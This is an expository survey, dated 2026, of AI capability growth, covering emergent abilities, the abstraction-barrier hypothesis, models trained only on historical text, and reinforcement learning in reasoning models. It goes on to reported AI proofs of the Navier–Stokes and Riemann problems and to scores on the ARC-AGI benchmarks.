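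### Whether abilities arrive suddenly

If models can exceed their sources, it matters whether they do so gradually, because a sudden jump would give people little warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, and the ability appeared at about 13 billion weights. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they pointed out that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

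In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from how the task is scored. If a ten-step task counts as solved only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, solves it with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of solving the whole task |
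|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply, although both describe the same models. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving each task would most likely solve none of a hundred and seem to have no ability. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that over 92% of the claimed cases in one large collection of tests came from two scoring rules that give no credit for nearly correct answers. They also produced artificial "emergence" in image networks just by choosing a suitable score.

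They were right that a score can rise sharply without a sharp change in the model. But the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Anyone who wants to know when models will prove theorems has to count only fully correct proofs, because one false step makes a proof invalid. The explanation also doesn't cover every case. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until the models' text prediction reached a certain quality, even under scores that give partial credit.

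More recent evidence mostly points to gradual improvement. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) gave a programming test to models trained only on text from before 1931, with a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem. Allowing that many attempts helps detect slight ability, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has nearly a 10% chance of at least one success in a hundred. The results were poor but improved slowly and steadily with the size of the training run.

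The broadest evidence comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. It combines results from many tests by a method called benchmark stitching. If two models have taken one test and one of them has taken another test with a third model, the overlap makes it possible to compare all three. The method estimates an ability $C$ for each model, and a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $a$ for each test, so that the model's expected score is close to

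$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*, the best score on the index rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 with o1 in December 2024, 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The score rose about 9 points a year over the first interval and 16 over the last. Epoch AI finds that progress became about 90% faster after April 2024. A later analysis of the index's frontier, also from September 2026, gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. So the rise has been steady for the last two years, after a fairly clear acceleration. Developers also began to rely more on reinforcement learning in 2024, but the timing doesn't prove that this caused the acceleration.

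Scores on a single test can rise startlingly fast even when the index rises steadily. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.3. A model with an ability of 140 would score about 5% on it, and one with an ability of 160 would score about 95%. At 14 points a year, the best models would cross that range in 17 months. Someone who watched only this test would report a sudden breakthrough, even though the index had risen at its usual rate.

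The index is an average, so a new ability could appear abruptly without moving it much. Its points also have no fixed meaning in human terms, because they come from comparing models with one another. Genewein and colleagues say this method has predicted performance well. They say the same of the older "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the computing power spent on it, but add that these have failed in some cases.

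This gradual progress comes from developers training new models, not from changes inside a released one. It therefore reflects the first two meanings of "evolve", which are redesign by people and learning in training.

### The abstraction barrier

Everything so far is consistent with a model that never has a really new idea. Genewein and colleagues discuss this possibility as the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis proposed by one of them, Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force, cause and species. The models absorb and recombine these concepts very well, but they may have no way to form a new basic concept from raw observations, as people did over thousands of years of looking, guessing and testing.

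On this view, rapid progress on tests shows less than it seems to, because people wrote the tests and can check the answers. A model may be approaching the limit of what people have already conceptualised, and may slow down when it gets there. Its superiority would come only from speed and memory. Deutsch expects the same of machines in general, though for a different reason.

Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern language model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

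This is probably true, but it would be just as true of any person. No scholar of 1650 could have reached general relativity by reading and thinking alone. It took about 250 years, many generations of physicists and many instruments. A fair comparison would give the model the same time and the same chance to observe and experiment, or require a much smaller step. Demis Hassabis, quoted by Levine and colleagues, has proposed a better test, which is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, the mathematics of curved space and an unexplained irregularity in Mercury's orbit, so the main thing missing was the idea itself.

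Lerchner also gives a philosophical reason for the barrier. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues that a physical process counts as computation only if someone with experiences decides which physical states count as which symbols. As Genewein and colleagues present the hypothesis, a computer without such an experiencer can't discover new basic concepts either. But *The Abstraction Fallacy* is about whether a machine can be conscious, and a machine might form useful concepts whether or not it is, just as a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without feeling warm. The argument would limit a machine's abilities only if some useful concept were out of reach for anything that doesn't feel, and that doesn't follow from the claim about symbols alone.

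AlphaZero is some evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis, because it trained without human games and still found things that grandmasters could learn from. But it could act and see the results, so it doesn't refute a weaker version, that text alone isn't enough.

It is also hard to say what would count as a new basic concept. Calculus grew out of older work on areas and tangents. If Newton's contribution counts as recombination, then models that only recombine could achieve a lot. If it doesn't, the hypothesis needs a test that distinguishes new concepts from recombination, and Genewein and colleagues don't give one.

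They treat the barrier as an open question and suggest two ways past it. A very large number of models working together might exceed human level even if each one stayed near it. Or models could learn more from sensors and experiments and less from text, in which case experiments would limit the pace of discovery.

### Models that have read only old books

Several groups have begun to build models similar to the one in the thought experiment. Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model about half that size, trained on text from 1700 to 1913. Neither group reports that its model made a scientific discovery.

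Talkie, a language model trained only on text from before 1931, and so before digital computers, could solve a few programming problems from examples. Each correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one problem, it saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. It solved this by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. This seems reasonable, but people knew long before 1931 that subtraction reverses addition, and the example supplied the rest of the program.

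Another project, GPT-1900, has tried to approach a real discovery. Its developer used reinforcement learning to train a model to explain observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* model card gives one version a score of 0.58 on a physics evaluation and describes it as an early milestone. Even a much better score would not show how much the model had discovered, because someone who already knew twentieth-century physics chose the observations, and choosing the right puzzle was a large part of the work of physicists at the time.

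All these projects also suffer from leakage, which is later knowledge that gets into the training text. A scanned book from 1880 may have a modern introduction, a footnote or the wrong date in the catalogue. An early version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed, and the 13-billion-weight version can state that Germany was divided after the Second World War. The *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* card reports that the standard GPT-1900 base model was trained on some text from after 1900. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the physics versions build on a model that had extra training on physics texts from before 1905. Such texts could include Max Planck's quantum explanation of the radiation from hot objects, published in 1900, and this radiation is one of the puzzles the model is supposed to reason about.

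Modern knowledge can also enter during later training. Levine and colleagues trained talkie to converse by having a current language model judge its answers, and an early version then answered in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent such effects by allowing only training answers whose words came from an old source passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". They also checked their cutoff with descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Models with a historical cutoff gave lower probabilities to descriptions of events after that date, while a modern model's probabilities changed little across the centuries. The cutoff evidently works for the most part, but a single leaked page could spoil a test of discovery.

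Leakage can produce a false success, and a failure wouldn't prove much at present because the models are weak. On a set of easy school-science questions, Luo and colleagues' model got 43% right and talkie 56%, while a modern model smaller than both got 77%. Some of these questions assume later knowledge. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a twin trained on modern web pages and found that leaving out such questions roughly halved the gap in knowledge. Bad scans also make learning less efficient. With the usual scanning software, a model learns from old texts only about 30% as efficiently as from copies typed by people.

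The thought experiment assumes the usual quantity of training text, but that much text doesn't exist from before Newton. Luo and colleagues had 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from two centuries. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT of 2022. That would be a much better test than any so far, but few people would expect a model of that ability to discover general relativity. For now, giving the strongest current models unsolved problems is a more direct way to look for new ideas. Mathematics suits this well because a computer can often check a proof, so no laboratory is needed.

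## Reasoning models and unsolved mathematical problems

The systems that now work on open problems are reasoning models, which are language models trained with reinforcement learning to write out long working before they answer. Researchers disagree about what this training does. It may give a model abilities that its base model lacked, and so take it beyond the text people wrote, or it may only make the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

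### Learning from answers that a program can check

This training needs problems with checkable answers, such as exam questions whose answer is a number, or programming tasks with tests that a correct program passes. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one common method for its R1 models in 2025:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, for example eight. They differ because the program picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities.
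2. A checking program gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It doesn't judge the working.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average $\bar r$, and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of how much the rewards vary:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

4. It then adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

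If two of the eight attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

So a model has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, about 15% of groups of eight attempts will contain a right answer. If the chance is one in a million, the first right answer will take about 125,000 groups on average. AlphaZero didn't have this difficulty, because one side can win a game even when both play at random. Random text almost never solves an equation, so a reasoning model's first successes depend on what its base model learned from people.

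DeepSeek reported that this training raised a base model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, without using any human-written solutions.

### One attempt or many

A low score on single attempts doesn't tell us whether the base model lacked an ability or just rarely used it. To find out, researchers let a model try each problem many times and measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, it fails with probability $1-p$. All $k$ attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and so

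$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves a problem 2% of the time. The chance that it fails 256 times in a row is $0.98^{256}$, or about 0.6%, so it has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone who ran it only once would probably conclude that it couldn't solve the problem.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using several families of models and tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts.

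Suppose, for example, that the base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test, and that training raises this to 90% on seven problems in ten but lowers it to zero on the other three.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

Training can lower a model's chance of solving some problems because the probabilities of its possible approaches must add up to 1. If one approach solves most of the practice problems, training keeps making it more likely, and a rare approach needed for only a few problems may disappear.

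Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probabilities to the reasoning that the trained models produced. They concluded that the trained models' abilities come from the base model and can't go beyond it. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did add new patterns of reasoning.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Some of the base models' successes may have been luck. Answers in the American competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have about a 23% chance of including the right one. In 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its working were right. On this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on competition problems even with many attempts. But another language model judged the working, and it could have made mistakes.

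Researchers at the chip company Nvidia responded with a 2025 study of longer training, *ProRL*. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model had failed on every attempt, and the gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. This is decent evidence that a short training run can understate what reinforcement learning does. It is weaker evidence about base models, because the starting model had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's solutions. A model can also fail many times at a task that it has a small chance of solving.

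Artificial tasks avoid some of these problems because researchers can control what a model has seen. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) invented operations on strings of letters and taught a model to perform each one separately. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations, and the model learned to handle longer combinations it had never practised. Ordinary training on the same material didn't achieve this. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) found that reinforcement learning increased success over many attempts only when the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. If this holds for ordinary mathematics, it could explain much of the disagreement. New skill would come from problems of intermediate difficulty, because easy ones mostly make a model more reliable and impossible ones produce no successes to reward.

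Reliability and ability are also hard to separate on long tasks. Suppose a proof needs 200 steps, and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will succeed about 13% of the time. With enough attempts, the base model could in principle have produced the same proof, or any other text. But nobody can make over a billion attempts at every long proof, so for practical purposes the trained model can do something new.

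None of these experiments tested the systems that solve open problems. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models behind their strongest systems, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them.

### From known answers to open problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems whose answers a program can check, and its Tier 4 problems are research-level. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no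 longer distinguish the strongest models.

The two scores come from different versions of the test, but corrections to the problems can't explain most of such a large rise. However, all of the test's problems already had known answers. FrontierMath's Erdős set contains 68 problems that were still open, and AI solved two in a run with a fixed budget. That success rate, about 3%, is much lower than headlines about individual successes suggest. A larger budget would allow more attempts, but how much it would help depends on whether the model's chance of solving each of the other 66 is small or practically zero.

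Pass@k is useful for measuring models, but it also matters in practice for open problems, because mathematicians need only one correct proof. The number of failed attempts doesn't matter as long as there is a way to identify the correct proof. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, often makes this possible.

### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

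The first very famous problem to yield was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For a fluid that nobody can compress, they are:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ is the pressure, $\nu$ is the viscosity (how thick the fluid is) and $f$ is an outside force, such as stirring. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The second equation keeps the volume of each piece constant.

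In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow described by the Navier-Stokes equations must stay smooth if it starts smooth. The alternative is a blow-up, in which the speed somewhere grows without limit within a finite time. Real water can't do this, so a blow-up would mean that the equations had stopped describing it.

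A blow-up is hard to rule out because the fluid's total energy limits its speed too weakly. Suppose a whirl shrinks to half its length, width and height while its speed doubles. Energy per unit of volume grows with the square of the speed, so it rises fourfold, but the volume falls to an eighth. The whirl therefore has half its earlier energy, and it could in principle keep shrinking and speeding up forever without needing more energy than it started with.

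On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal systems had proved that a blow-up can happen. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* describes the construction. The fluid begins at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches along its axis, and its core shrinks as it speeds up. The force has to stay smooth throughout, because an infinite force could trivially produce an infinite speed.

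International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI first used nearly 100 agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and exchange messages. They took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then ran about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and they produced a proof after 88 hours and 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computation cost $6–10 million.

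Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the Lean code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree that the proof was correct. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled". It has not awarded the prize, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. OpenAI has said it won't claim the money.

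The official problem allows an outside force in a proof of blow-up, but many mathematicians also want to know whether blow-up can happen without one. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper that claims it can. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, they had not yet released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, and nobody else can fully check the paper without it.

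### Hundreds of manuscripts

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős by finding a counterexample. Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only very slightly faster than $n$.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results among them. Many come with a Lean proof, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports OpenAI's warning that results without one could contain errors. OpenAI released three more results on 26 October. The 722 manuscripts show that the successes aren't rare flukes, but calculating a success rate would also require counting the failures.

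Genewein and colleagues mention two further claims, both in theoretical computer science.

- The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns puzzles in which each of $n$ switches is on or off and the settings must satisfy a list of simple conditions. According to the hypothesis, the time that the hardest puzzles take must grow exponentially with $n$. Anthropic's model Claude and OpenAI have each produced a possible refutation, which Genewein and colleagues call only a candidate. Even a correct one wouldn't provide the fast method that van Rooij and colleagues assumed to be impossible in their argument about learning.
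- The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies, roughly, that quantum computers can't have an enormous advantage on most inputs to a problem that lacks special structure. Here there is a proposed proof in Lean, which makes it easier to check than the refutations. But people still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the conjecture.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the October manuscripts is about the Riemann zeta function. For suitable numbers $s$, it is

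$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s}=\prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

The sum runs over all whole numbers and the product over all primes, so the function connects the two. Mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the real part of $s$ is 1/2 wherever the function equals zero, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

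The positions of the zeros determine how regularly the primes thin out. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and Gauss's formula estimates about 78,627, which is 129 too many (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). If Riemann was right, the error for primes below $x$ never grows much faster than $\sqrt{x}$, which is 1,000 in this case.

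OpenAI's October manuscript claimed to prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which requires only that no zero has a real part above some fixed number $\theta$ less than 1. The error then can't grow much faster than $x^\theta$. If $\theta$ were 0.9, the limit for $x = 10^{20}$ would be around $10^{18}$, whereas the full hypothesis would give around $10^{10}$. No one had previously proved even this weaker version. Mathematicians knew that the zeros lie some distance from the line where the real part is 1, but the distance they could prove shrank towards 0 as the zeros' imaginary parts grew.

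Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They gave four reasons:

- Experts had already checked that Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis correctly.
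- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. A proof of a subtly easier statement would have failed this test.
- Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

The last precaution matters because Lean, like any program, has had bugs. Lean's kernel, the small part that checks each logical step, exists in several versions, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also checked which assumptions the code uses. Its five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms,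 so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption. His check also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture.

This is stronger evidence of correctness than most new proofs get. It also indirectly supports OpenAI's October claim, even if OpenAI's own argument contains a mistake, because the quasi-Riemann hypothesis follows from the full one. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize for this result either. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, calls the announcement historic but predicts that reaching a rigorous human understanding will be arduous.

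On the same day as Alpöge's proof, Alessandro Masullo released a draft of about 900 pages, written without AI, that sets out a possible route of his own. Datta reports that it still has gaps, and mathematicians have not yet established whether it works.

### New concepts or known methods

A correct proof can still consist entirely of old ideas. The quasi-Riemann proof is the best case for examining this, because OpenAI released a 199-page paper with it and specialists have had time to study it. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that the proof relies heavily on things people had "toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. On his account, the new part was combining them and being willing to follow the combination through to the end.

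This was enough to prove something that Keating never expected to see in his lifetime, though it sounds less impressive than inventing a concept. People already had many of the ideas the proof needed, but hadn't managed to prove the result with them. A mathematician who wants to try an unpromising combination of five techniques may have to spend years learning them, with a good chance of having nothing to publish afterwards. A model has already been trained on texts about all five, and a failed attempt only wastes computing time.

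The counterexample to Erdős's conjecture seems to be a similar case. The Fields Medalist Tim Gowers said that the model used highly non-trivial mathematics that people had produced. But he doesn't think any person should get credit for the solution itself, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports.

The Riemann proof might be different. In March 2026 Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said he was fairly sure that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Keating's first impression was that this proof uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to tell how much of it is deep new theory and how much is existing technique. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, says mathematicians know it is correct but "just don't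 know what the proof is".

Alpöge's note gives only hints. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with suggesting that the number of links in a chain of theta lifts should grow as the square root of a quantity $X$ in the argument. A theta lift is an established way to turn one highly symmetric function into another, so each link is a known method, though the long chain may be new. Nobody can judge its importance from this detail alone, and Alpöge admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics involved.

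The length of the code doesn't settle the question either. Datta reports that one team compressed the 17 million lines to about 76,000, less than half a per cent of the original, so the original contained a lot of repetition or unnecessary detail. The shorter version could still contain a new idea, which should be easier to find there.

Two comparisons with games suggest different answers. Howlett (2026), in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, reports that one mathematician likened the Navier–Stokes result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which relied mostly on search. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates thinks the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", the AlphaGo move against Lee Sedol that professionals at first took for a mistake. Yates's comparison will fit only if mathematicians can learn from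 an idea in the proof, as the grandmasters learned from some of AlphaZero's ideas.

If reasoning models do find a genuinely new concept, that will be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that models can only recombine human concepts. If they don't, the barrier may still exist, but it will be much further out than many people thought and would not rule out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

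### What people and computing power contributed

The proofs don't yet give mathematicians all the understanding they want from a proof. Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript, and Gómez-Serrano said it would need serious rewriting before people could learn much from it. Training may be part of the reason, because a checking program can reward a correct answer but can't easily reward an explanation that helps somebody else think.

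People chose the problems after decades of identifying which questions matter, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had written precise statements of seven of them. OpenAI began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium Prize Problems, according to its announcement, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). The rumours were partly wrong, but learning that a problem may be within reach can justify an effort that would otherwise seem hopeless. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related equations for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admits, but OpenAI denies having used their work.

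A person also guided the research behind the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge chose the approach and steered it towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His guidance makes it hard to tell what Claude could have done alone. An untrained person might have got nowhere with the same model, but Alpöge could not have written the proof without Claude.

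Search and selection also contributed a great deal. If all 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. NPR reports that the Navier–Stokes work took around 130 billion of the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried. OpenAI tried every open Millennium Prize Problem and announced a solution to one, so the method was far from certain to succeed. The agents also built on one another's messages, and the process ended with a Lean check. This partly resembles variation and selection, although nothing suggests that OpenAI bred the agents themselves. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has also produced mathematical results, is much closer to evolution in that respect.

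These systems are superhuman in the narrow sense at some kinds of mathematical research. On the Riemann hypothesis, one person working with a model outdid a field that had tried for 167 years. This is close to the comparison with groups that Genewein and colleagues require, but they require an AI system to outperform groups reliably and on virtually any problem. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models which solve the hardest problems in mathematics could still struggle to plan a wedding, because no program can check the answer.

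It is less clear whether the models were frozen. NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?* reports that OpenAI used an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The wording is ambiguous but suggests that this model had been in training since 28 August, days before the attempt began. The article leaves open whether the agents ran on a saved copy whose weights stayed fixed for the 88 hours. Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude for weeks, and Anthropic could have replaced it with a newer version in that time.

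But neither account requires the weights to have changed in response to the problem. The agents could keep their partial results in messages and files, and Alpöge could carry ideas from one session to the next. If the weights stayed fixed, the model itself learned nothing about fluids from its century of work, and a new copy would have to read the proof to know it.

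## ARC-AGI puzzles and the question of new architectures

Some researchers think that more training won't make language models surpass people in general ability, because the models are the wrong kind of system. The ARC-AGI tests are a good way to examine this claim. Language models did badly on them for years, which critics took as a sign that the models lacked something basic. The best scores have since risen to nearly 100%, so we can ask what the models needed to improve.

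### Having a skill and acquiring one

François Chollet introduced the first ARC test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or practice. AlphaZero, for instance, trained on nearly three billion positions. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires a new skill. His full formula averages over many tasks, but the main idea is in one fraction:

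$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

The top of the ratio is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. The bottom is how much of the solution the system started with, plus how much relevant information it received while learning. Suppose two people reach the same standard at a new card game, one after five hands and the other after five hundred. The faster learner has the higher ratio, unless she already knew a very similar game.

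Chollet therefore wanted puzzles that people couldn't easily prepare a system for. The puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which children have very early. It includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things act towards goals.

### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid follows from the first by an unstated rule. The solver then gets a new grid and has to produce the second grid of the pair. In one practice puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background. Most people see within seconds that the black areas the lines completely enclose turn yellow and everything else stays the same.

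Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, often combine several rules. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying actions and seeing what changes, then plan how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one game as a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player clicks controls that lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured parts.

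The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. When the test launched, a completed level earned

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the model took and $h$ is the human baseline. If the baseline was 10, a model that took 20 actions earned 25%, and one that took 100 earned 1%. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, and half of those people needed at least that many actions. So a typical person scores well below 100%, even though people can solve every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

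### The scores

On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in September 2026. The 95.0% score is in both OpenAI's own table and ARC Prize's *Results*, where GPT-6.2 has led with 95.8% since November.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose sharply in less than a year. At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's revised paper. Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. With memory features that OpenAI had designed, Astra scored 99.9%. The available source for newer scores under the standard conditions is Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on results that ARC Prize announced on 4 December.

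| Model | Date (2026) | Standard conditions | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list of results puts both kinds of ARC-AGI-3 score in one column without labeling them. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from that list. It presumably belongs in the last column, since the same model scored 81.2% under standard conditions.

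### Why one model has two scores

A language model takes in text or images and produces text, so another program, called a harness, has to show it the game, carry out its chosen action, and control how much of the earlier play it can still see.

ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately simple and treats every model alike. It keeps the record of a model's moves and any notes it writes, but discards the private reasoning that led to each move. The version OpenAI examined in July also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

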